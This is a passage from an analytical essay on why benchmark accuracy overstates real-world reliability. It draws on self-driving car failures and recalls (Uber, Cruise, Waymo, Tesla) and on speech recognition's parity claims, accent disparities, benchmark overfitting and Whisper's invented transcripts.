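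The model assumes that one example fixes a type for good, which is too optimistic. Koopman says that retraining sometimes doesn't work, and points to Waymo's trouble with school buses. Novikov's version of the model allows for this, and also for retraining that damages something the system could already do. Suppose that each time a type comes up, a system that can't handle it has a 90% chance of learning to, and a system that can handle it has a 1% chance of losing the ability. The system's success rate levels off at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or 98.9%, however much data it gets. That is just short of two nines. To get more nines, developers have to make sure that new training almost never undoes old training.

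### Simulating rare situations

Developers can build rare situations in a simulator and train on them without waiting for them to happen. In the model, this lets developers make rare types as common as they want.

Choosing training examples deliberately can greatly reduce the number needed. If someone gave the lost-property camera one example of each of the 1,000 most common types, it would reach 99.94%. If it learned only from items people handed in, it would need about 1.3 million of them to do as well. Novikov works out the best mix of examples for a given training budget. With a small budget, the best mix leaves out the rarest types, while with a large one it includes nearly equal numbers of every type. In his example with four types, 20 examples drawn at their natural frequencies give an expected success rate of 97.6%, and 20 drawn equally from all four give 99.7%.

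In a 2018 talk, Koopman objected that simulation only tests things you have thought of. Developers can simulate a child running out from behind a van in every kind of weather, and they can combine familiar objects automatically, which should catch some of the combinations that worry him. They can't deliberately include a type of event that hasn't occurred to anyone, though a simulator that varies enough things at random might produce one by accident. The simulation also has to be realistic enough for its results to carry over to the road. Simulation can therefore make the known part of the tail of rare situations easier to cover, and the difficulty of each further nine then depends on how much of the tail is still unknown.

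### Waymo's scaling laws

Waymo has published the most detailed evidence on how driving software improves with data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. Each network received five seconds of history, including the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

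The prediction error fell steadily as the team increased computing power more than a hundredfold and enlarged the network and dataset along with it. The curve was close to a power law plus a constant, so it was flattening towards an error above zero. Some of that remaining error must exist because nobody can predict exactly what other people will do. The researchers suspect that the limited data and the simplified description of each scene also contributed.

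To test driving as well as prediction, Waymo's team adapted the networks to control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among other road users that were partly recorded and partly simulated. Networks trained with more compute failed in fewer of these runs. Earlier studies had often found that better predictions didn't lead to better driving, but those studies compared networks of different designs, whereas Waymo's team changed only the scale.

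These results support the view that more data and computing power make the software better, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got significantly further or less far along the route than the human driver had. The paper reports only one total for all three kinds of failure, so the total could have fallen mostly because fewer cars were too hesitant. The researchers say that their range of computing power was too narrow to establish a power law for these failures.

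The runs were also short, covering about a tenth of a mile in 30 seconds at the average speed in the training data. It would take around ten million ordinary runs to match the million miles between surprises in Koopman's example. Waymo chose its test scenarios to be interesting and varied, so each one is more informative than an ordinary tenth of a mile, but the failure count can't be converted into failures per mile. The networks also received a description of the scene produced by other software, so the test couldn't measure how often a car would overlook something unusual.

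The training data contained few serious events. At the average American rates that RAND used, 5.6 million miles of driving would involve about 11 reported crashes and about a 6% chance of a death. For a given amount of computing power, the best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed much more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres. If so, choosing the data more carefully might help more than collecting more of the same. They cite a study of 30,000 hours of driving in which adding examples of rare scenarios brought large gains.

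## Self-driving cars from perception tests to driverless service

The fourth premise was that perception is the main obstacle in the whole driving task. Waymo's scaling study gave one reason to doubt this, because the networks received a finished description of each scene and some still crashed or got stuck in simulation. Failures on real roads provide better evidence. Since 2018, investigators, regulators and the companies themselves have described several in enough detail to show which part of the driving went wrong. In most of them, the car had detected the thing that mattered.

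### The parts of the driving task

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. A detector would get full credit on the KITTI benchmark for drawing a box around the van, but the car also has to work out whether the van is parked or waiting for a light, whether the cyclist next to it is about to swing out, and whether there is time to pass before an oncoming bus arrives.

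Engineers usually split this work into stages. Perception software combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next several seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and control software turns these into steering and braking. Some newer systems merge the stages into one large network, which still has to solve the same problems.

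Predicting what people will do is difficult partly because they react to the car. When the car needs to merge, the driver behind may make room only once it starts to move over. A car that assumes nobody will make room can wait a long time at the end of a ramp.

Planning means trading one danger against another. A simple planner scores each possible path by multiplying the chance of each bad outcome by its severity, then picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose a lorry has broken down on a freeway and the next lane is behind a row of cones. Braking hard carries a 2% chance of a rear-end crash, which the engineers have given a severity of 100, so that path scores 2. They have given driving into a closed lane a severity of 10. If the perception software gives only a 10% chance that the lane is closed, that path scores 1, and the car drives in between the cones. It would have stayed out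 if the software had given a 50% chance, or if the engineers had set the severity at 50, because either change raises the score to 5. The same bad decision can therefore come from poor recognition or from poorly chosen severity ratings.

The car also has to read context. Koopman's example was a stop sign in a road worker's hand, which the car must treat differently from the same sign on a pole. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a detector that reports the light as red is correct, but the car should follow the officer. It must also recognise when it can't cope and ask for help or stop somewhere safe. It will make avoidable mistakes if it asks too rarely and block the street if it asks too often.

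### From a demonstration drive to a public service

The car that gave Karpathy his perfect drive in about 2014 belonged to a project that Google started in 2009. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode through Austin in one of the project's cars with nobody else on board. The project became Waymo in 2016 and began charging for rides around Phoenix at the end of 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, about six years after Karpathy's drive. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023 and did not offer the public freeway trips until November 2025.

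In 2014, carmakers expected to automate freeways before city streets. That order made sense for a car with a licensed driver as the fallback, because freeways have no junctions or parked vans and usually no pedestrians, which makes perception easier. Waymo automated city streets first. Presumably this was mainly because a driverless car that can't handle a situation can usually just stop on a city street, while stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. If perception had been the main obstacle, we would expect freeways to have come first.

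By November 2026, Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Based on the recall figures in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), its fleet had grown to about 4,488 cars, two and a half times the estimate for August 2025. Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. State data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

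### The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. At that speed, a car covers about 360 feet in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 100 feet.

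The car did not brake in time because its software kept switching its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it never detected that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It calculated that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second because the engineers had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

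Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on a safety driver to intervene. She was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

To avoid Herzberg, the car needed to detect that something was crossing the road, and it had more than five seconds of sensor data with which to do so. A better classifier would have labelled her a pedestrian, which could be taken as support for the fourth premise, but the car could have avoided her without that label.

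On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car moved out of traffic instead of staying still. Engineers hired by Cruise found that a side camera had her legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

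Perception did fail here, but a human driver would have known that she was under the car without seeing her, having hit her a moment before. The extra harm came from a safety feature, pulling over after a collision, which is sensible after a scrape with another car but dangerous when a person is underneath.

### Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers

Waymo's record is much better than these two cases suggest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

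At the American rates RAND used, 270 million miles of human driving would lead to about 200 reported injuries and three deaths. Three deaths are too few for a useful comparison, but an 82% cut in injury crashes over that distance is far too large to be chance. A more serious concern is that Waymo chose the method and made the comparison itself.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently compared driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion miles that people drove in those cities from 2021 to 2024.

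Waymo's crash rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because Waymo has to report even minor bumps, while people often don't. The researchers therefore reviewed 736 reported crashes involving Waymo's vehicles and judged that 22% were serious enough for a police report. The car had been driving itself in 64 of these. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the resulting rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the margin of error is about 25%, so Waymo's true rate was probably between 1.0 and 1.6, still well below the human rate.

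The advantage varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo was still testing there and had driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. I would also be cautious about the San Francisco figure without knowing how many of the 64 crashes happened there.

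The comparison is biased against Waymo in some ways and towards it in others. According to IIHS, people never report about half of their crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone, so it sets a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would. In 31 of the Waymo crashes the car was also empty, so nobody inside it could be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. This inflates the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found, and probably the company's own 82% figure too, but it can't explain the drop in injuries to pedestrians.

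Eric Teoh, the study's lead author, warned that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. The study also stops at the end of 2024, before Waymo began carrying the public on freeways and before most of the failures that have since worried regulators.

### School buses, floodwater and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars started setting off too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had long included a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In September, Waymo rolled out a new way of predicting other road users'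 intentions. As a side effect, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. The update changed how the cars behaved around school buses without making them any worse at seeing the buses.

Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that update. The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Later changes may have worked, but citations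 are an incomplete measure, since the first incident that Waymo traced to the fault didn't lead to one.

A different weakness appeared on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. The road had a 40 mph limit, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

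The freeway failures were more persistent. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed the failures to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", the same two faults as in the example of the broken-down lorry. It suspended freeway driving, changed the software to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight, and resumed freeway rides over the summer.

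Incidents in closed lanes then recurred. Rivers counts eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must prove it can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return. The following week, Waymo also withdrew from freeways in the other states, and on 19 November it filed another recall. At the end of the month, its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

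Waymo filed a second recall the same day, about intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

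| Failure | What the car detected | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2018 | An object, 5.6 seconds ahead | Unstable classification, prediction, delayed braking, inattentive safety driver |
| Cruise, 2023 | The pedestrian, then only her legs | Wrong account of the collision, harmful fallback |
| Waymo, school buses | The bus | Prediction and priorities |
| Waymo, flood | The water | Planning |
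| Waymo, closed lanes in spring 2026 | Unclear | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic | The officer, until hidden | Response once the officer was out of view |

The table can't show how common each type of failure is, because it includes only cases that led to an investigation or a recall, and companies supplied most of the explanations. It also covers only cars with lidar and years of work on perception behind them. Perception may well have been the main obstacle in 2012, and progress on it may be why most of the remaining failures have other causes.

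A test of drawing boxes around objects doesn't measure whether a system understands that a row of cones means a closed lane. The fourth premise holds only if perception is defined broadly enough to include that understanding, but then the first premise fails, because the score no longer measures the ability it is named after.

### How a safer fleet can keep making the same mistake

The crash statistics are consistent with the recalls because failures in a situation that makes up a tiny share of miles barely affect the average over all miles.

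Suppose a fleet has a fifth of the human crash rate everywhere except in one situation, which accounts for one mile in 10,000. In that situation it has ten times the human rate. If people crash equally often in both, the fleet's overall rate, as a share of the human one, is

0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.201

The fleet is 79.9% safer than human drivers rather than 80%. Even if it were a thousand times as dangerous as human drivers in that one situation, it would still be 70% safer overall.

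The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November did not affect the crash statistics, because none caused a collision. Waymo drives about 14 million miles in California in 40 days, so the incidents were also rare, at less than one per million miles. To judge the danger, a regulator would want to know how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, but Waymo's July recall report does not include that number.

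Because self-driving cars share software, their rare mistakes come in groups. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars made that mistake on one day. Passengers and other drivers benefit most from the lower crash rate, while the people at risk from these mistakes are construction workers, who face cars driving into their work area at speed.

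Shared software should also make mistakes easier to correct, since one update reaches every car within days, while human drivers have to learn separately. But the update has to work, and after Waymo's first updates for school buses and construction zones, cars still made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

The freeway ban may lead to more injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. No separate crash rate for Waymo's freeway driving has settled this. The ban still seems reasonable, because the earlier correction had failed and a single car at freeway speed could kill several workers.

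### Remote help and where the cars may go

Waymo's driverless cars can get help from remote workers. When the software is uncertain how to proceed, the car stops or slows and sends a question to a worker, who can answer it or suggest a path. The car's software still does the steering and braking, unlike in remote driving, where a person controls the car from a distance.

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 161,824 such stops in California. Hubbard calculates that this is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The average passenger ride is 4.25 miles, so roughly one ride in 50 would include a stop if the stops were spread evenly. Over the same three months, Waymo reported 201 collisions, including minor ones, which means there were about 800 requests for help for every collision. Some of those requests must have prevented crashes, though many probably concerned cars that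 were merely stuck.

The number of stops per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, while the collision rate fell. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, but there is no sign yet that the cars need less help.

Remote help works best when cars request it at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark, and some blocked the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 that day, but that they sometimes request confirmation from a person. The requests came all at once, and the responses were late. California's figures average a little over one stop a minute. If 500 cars each sent one request within ten minutes, the rate would be about 40 times that, and few companies would employ enough people to respond promptly.

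Remote workers can also be wrong. The NTSB described a case in Austin in January 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. The car had referred an uncertain situation to a person, as its designers intended, but the person's answer was wrong.

Waymo's other protection is its restricted operating domain. It can remove a road, a type of weather or a whole class of highway from that domain within hours, as it did with flood-prone roads, which is far faster than correcting the software. This keeps the cars safe but limits the service. After Waymo suspended freeway driving in May, its weekly rides in California fell from about 330,000 in April to 288,000 in July and August, although Hubbard can't establish how much of the fall the suspension caused.

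### Tesla's different approach

Tesla has tried to build self-driving cars without lidar or narrow limits on where they can drive. Its cars rely on cameras, and a large network learns to drive mainly from recordings of Tesla customers driving. Tesla sells the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which works on most roads but requires the owner to watch the road and take over when necessary. Because the owner supervises the car, Tesla can sell a system that is far less reliable than a driverless taxi must be, and collect data from every customer who uses it.

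The weak point of Tesla's driver-assistance software is the owner's attention, as the safety driver's attention was for Uber. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further deadly crashes in which the software was reportedly switched on. The federal records are redacted, so the public can learn little from them about whether the software, the driver or someone else was at fault.

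Tesla also runs driverless taxis, and its approach to them has come to look more like Waymo's. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) put the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000 in October 2026. The document opened a review of a petition alleging that they speed in school zones. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by a critic of the company, Motorhead (2026) points to five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports.

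The Cybercab, a model that Tesla built for this service, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the crashes happened in driverless service, all at about 5 miles per hour or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and without Tesla's mileage, nobody outside the company can turn these counts into a rate. IIHS could study Waymo only because Waymo publishes its miles.

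Years of driving by customers, on a scale no rival could match, did not get Tesla to a large driverless service before Waymo. Tesla's results so far don't show that cameras are too weak for driverless cars.

### Cost and regulation

Regulation is unlikely to be the main reason for the long delay, because driverless service also took years to arrive in Arizona, which had few rules. The state's governor invited companies to test there in 2015, and the NTSB later criticised the state for its lack of oversight, but Waymo did not open driverless rides to the public in Phoenix until 2020. California's permits probably did delay paid rides in San Francisco, perhaps by a year or two.

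The suspensions of 2026 are further evidence of this. California's order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides there too. It had already restricted driving on freeways after the Phoenix incidents in April, and on flood-prone roads the day one of its cars drove into the water. Fear of regulators and lawsuits may have influenced those decisions, but they followed actual mistakes by the cars.

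Cost explains the small number of driverless cars better than it explains their late arrival. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo had a rich parent company throughout, yet its driverless service still arrived late. Running a fleet is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, and the empty cars also needed remote help.

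Cost also depends on reliability. A taxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, because it still needs a driver and also carries a lot of extra equipment. The company starts to save on labour only when the car can drive reliably without that person, and it saves more as each remote worker can look after more cars. Cheaper sensors would have helped Waymo expand sooner, but they would not have let it remove the drivers from its cars in 2015.

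Even a crash rate well below that of human drivers may not be enough for further growth. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that companies wanting to expand will have to be "magnitudes safer". Like Koopman, he cautioned that past miles may not predict how safe cars will be when their software keeps changing. If the public does demand that much safety, Waymo will have to add further nines of reliability while adding new cities, weather and roads, where its cars will face unfamiliar situations.

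## Speech recognition after human parity

The fifth premise was that average human accuracy is enough for unsupervised use. Speech recognition is the natural test because systems matched professional transcribers on a standard benchmark in 2016 or 2017, depending on which measurement of the transcribers' accuracy you accept. Some uses of the technology were common long before then, and others still have problems.

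### What the word error rate counts

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript, so every error counts equally. Suppose a doctor dictates "um the scan did not show a fracture", which is eight words. Software that drops the "um" and software that drops the "not" both have an error rate of 1/8, or 12.5%, but the second transcript reports a fracture that the scan didn't show.

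Switchboard's official scoring is slightly more sensible because it treats hesitations such as "um" as optional, but it still counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the". In IBM's 2017 experiment, the best human transcript of a set of family phone calls left out "not" 13 times and added it 10 times. Some of these are probably harmless differences in how people write contractions. Together, the 13 omissions added only 0.06 percentage points to the error rate.

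### Two measurements of human transcribers

In 2000, Cambridge University achieved an error rate of 19.3% on conversational telephone speech, which *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) calls impressive for the time. IBM had reached 8.0% by 2015. Researchers usually put the human rate at about 4%. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft could trace that figure only to a "personal communication", so they measured human performance themselves.

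The test had two parts, Switchboard and CallHome. The CallHome calls are between friends and relatives, not strangers, and can be about anything. Microsoft added the recordings to a batch that a commercial vendor was transcribing for the company anyway, without saying they were a test. One person transcribed each segment, and a second listened to it and corrected the transcript. Like the software, they got short segments from one side of the call.

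IBM's transcribers had much better conditions. IBM's vendor chose them for their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three people transcribed everything independently, a fourth checked their work, and IBM took the most accurate result as the human score. In Microsoft's reply, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) put the total at 12 to 18 rounds of listening. They add that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and speaking styles.

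| | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1%, 5.2%, 5.6% | 6.8%, 7.6%, 7.8% |

Whether machines had reached parity on Switchboard depended on the transcriber used for comparison. IBM's system made fewer errors than one of the three transcribers and more than the other two. Later in 2017, Microsoft reduced its system's error rate to 5.1%, matching the best transcriber. On CallHome, IBM's system made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* called parity there "a distant dream".

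The IBM paper also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, but Stolcke and Droppo found that this overlap probably made little difference. Microsoft's system had a lower error rate on those 36 speakers than on the other four (5.9% against 7.5%). Human transcribers, who had not been trained on any of the speakers, showed nearly the same gap (6.0% against 7.7%), so the four were presumably just harder to understand.

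People and machines made similar mistakes. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed attendees a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance and asked which was which. The attendees were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The main difference in their mistakes was that the software often wrote "uh-huh" for "uh". People rarely confuse the two, because listeners say "uh-huh" to tell the other person to carry on, while speakers say "uh" when they haven't finished.

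Even some of the best evidence for parity does not show that machines can transcribe speech unsupervised, because the professionals they matched were not working unsupervised either. Both human scores come from transcripts that a second person had checked. In IBM's experiment, the check removed between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points of error on Switchboard.

### Dinner parties and office meetings

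On Switchboard, each caller speaks into their own telephone. The CHiME challenges, a series of speech recognition contests, moved on to people talking over each other in a room. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) introduced recordings of dinner parties, made with six microphone arrays around the home and microphones near the guests' ears. The next contest used the same recordings, which cover twenty real parties in real homes, according to *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020). More than three years after the parity claim, the organisers' baseline system got 51.76% of the words wrong on the development recordings, according to *Towards a Competitive End-to-End Speech Recognition for CHiME-6 Dinner Party Transcription* (2020).

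*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the two contests that followed. The best systems still had an error rate above 30% on the dinner party recordings. This figure understates the progress, because the newer score also requires the system to work out who said what. A correct word credited to the wrong guest counts as two errors, one missing word and one added word. When the organisers specified who was speaking when, error rates on these recordings fell noticeably.

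Office meetings are easier to transcribe. The best system had an error rate of about 11% on recordings of about six minutes with four to eight people. Most entries combined several recognition models, which made them slow. Even one of the most efficient took about two and a half times as long as the recording, so it would have needed about five hours to transcribe a two-hour dinner party.

### Whose speech the average describes

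An average error rate can also hide much higher error rates for some groups of speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using excerpts matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's the least, at 45% and 23%.

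Koenecke and colleagues suggested treating a transcript as unusable if its error rate was above 50%. The difference is starker by that standard: 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers were unusable, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which points to pronunciation rather than vocabulary. The services' vocabularies also included at least 98% of the words each group used. The groups differed by region too, since all the white speakers were from California and the Black speakers were from North Carolina, Washington, D.C., and Rochester, New York. But in Rochester, where the Black speakers used fewer features of African American English, their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento, so dialect seems to explain much of the gap.

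Recent tests suggest that accents are still a serious weakness. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) describes 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents. Even models with good average scores did much worse on some accents than on others. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), two models with error rates of about 2–3% on clearly read audiobooks reached about 38% on Nepali-accented English. One of them was a version of OpenAI's Whisper, which is no longer new. Differences in scoring rules may account for part of the increase, but surely not most of it. These tests don't repeat the 2020 comparison, so they don't show whether the accuracy gap between Black and white Americans has narrowed.

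Developers may not notice such failures if they rely on the usual rankings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) objects that the leaderboard's English recordings are mostly of North American and British speakers, so its rankings give little indication of how well a system would work in Lagos or Nairobi.

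As with ImageNet, models can also score well on public speech tests by learning the tests' own mistakes. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, studied 11 open models on recordings from the European Parliament. The official transcripts contain mistakes affecting about 3% of the words, such as leaving out "Thank you" before "Mr President". A perfectly faithful system would therefore have an error rate of about 3%, but the highest-scoring models often reproduced the mistakes. When the researchers silenced a spoken number in the recording, some models still transcribed it correctly.

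The effect often weakened when a generic synthetic voice spoke the same words. The models had apparently learned what the benchmark sounds like and followed its conventions only when the audio matched. This raises their scores without making them better, or necessarily worse, at transcribing other speakers. Lebryk and colleagues work for Hume AI, which sells voice software, but the silenced numbers are hard to explain any other way.

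### Sentences that nobody said

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes adds fluent sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied these additions, which leave no sign of an error in the transcript. Misheard words are often easier to notice. In an example from the paper, a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins".

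Researchers gave Whisper 13,140 short recordings of interviews, some with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. To find invented text, they ran each recording through Whisper twice, a few days or weeks apart, and looked for passages that differed between the two versions and were longer than the human transcript. In one recording, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a recipe in April 2023 and a different one in May.

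About 1.4% of the recordings produced transcripts with invented text. The true rate was probably higher, since this method misses any invention that came out the same both times. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful because they added violence, false names, relationships or illnesses, or phrases such as a request to visit a website. Inventions occurred in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Long pauses seem to explain part of this difference, because people with aphasia pause more and inventions were more common in recordings with more silence.

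Invented text barely changes the word error rate. If every invention were as long as the sentence it followed, inventions in 1.4% of the recordings would raise the rate by only 1.4 points, while Microsoft's and Apple's services were 8 points apart for white speakers in the 2020 study. The rate can't be calculated for a recording with no speech, because the number of errors is divided by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero.

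OpenAI seems to have reduced the problem quickly. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had led Whisper to produce invented text still did, though one of 250 others now did too. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on the same 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the other services might well fail on different ones.

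Later tests on noise support this. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer systems from other developers produced text for 25–29% of a set of noise recordings that should have produced none. Whisper's own rate depends heavily on the recordings. One study, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on another set, which fell to 27% when the researchers adjusted the network's internal signals. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with a different method. Researchers therefore know how to make invented text rarer, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that Whisper is still widely used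 and that developers train other models on its transcripts.

### Who catches the mistake

Dictation software for ordinary continuous speech went on sale in 1997, and YouTube introduced automatic captions in 2009, years before anyone claimed parity. Dictation is easier to transcribe than a phone call because one person speaks into a nearby microphone, but early users still had to correct a lot of words. They tolerated the errors because they knew what they had said and could see a mistake as soon as it appeared. Dictation software is worth having if fixing its errors takes less time than typing.

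Viewers who can hear the sound can check captions against it. A deaf viewer has only the caption and has to guess from context when it is wrong. An error rate that is a minor annoyance for a hearing viewer is therefore a barrier for a deaf one.

Meeting notes can be usable with even more transcription errors. Cornell and colleagues had a language model summarise transcripts of office meetings. Summaries of transcripts with error rates above 50% scored roughly as well as summaries of the best transcripts, which had error rates of about 11%. Another language model scored the summaries and may have missed small factual mistakes. Still, people who attended the meeting can usually correct a summary, and mistakes in it often have little consequence.

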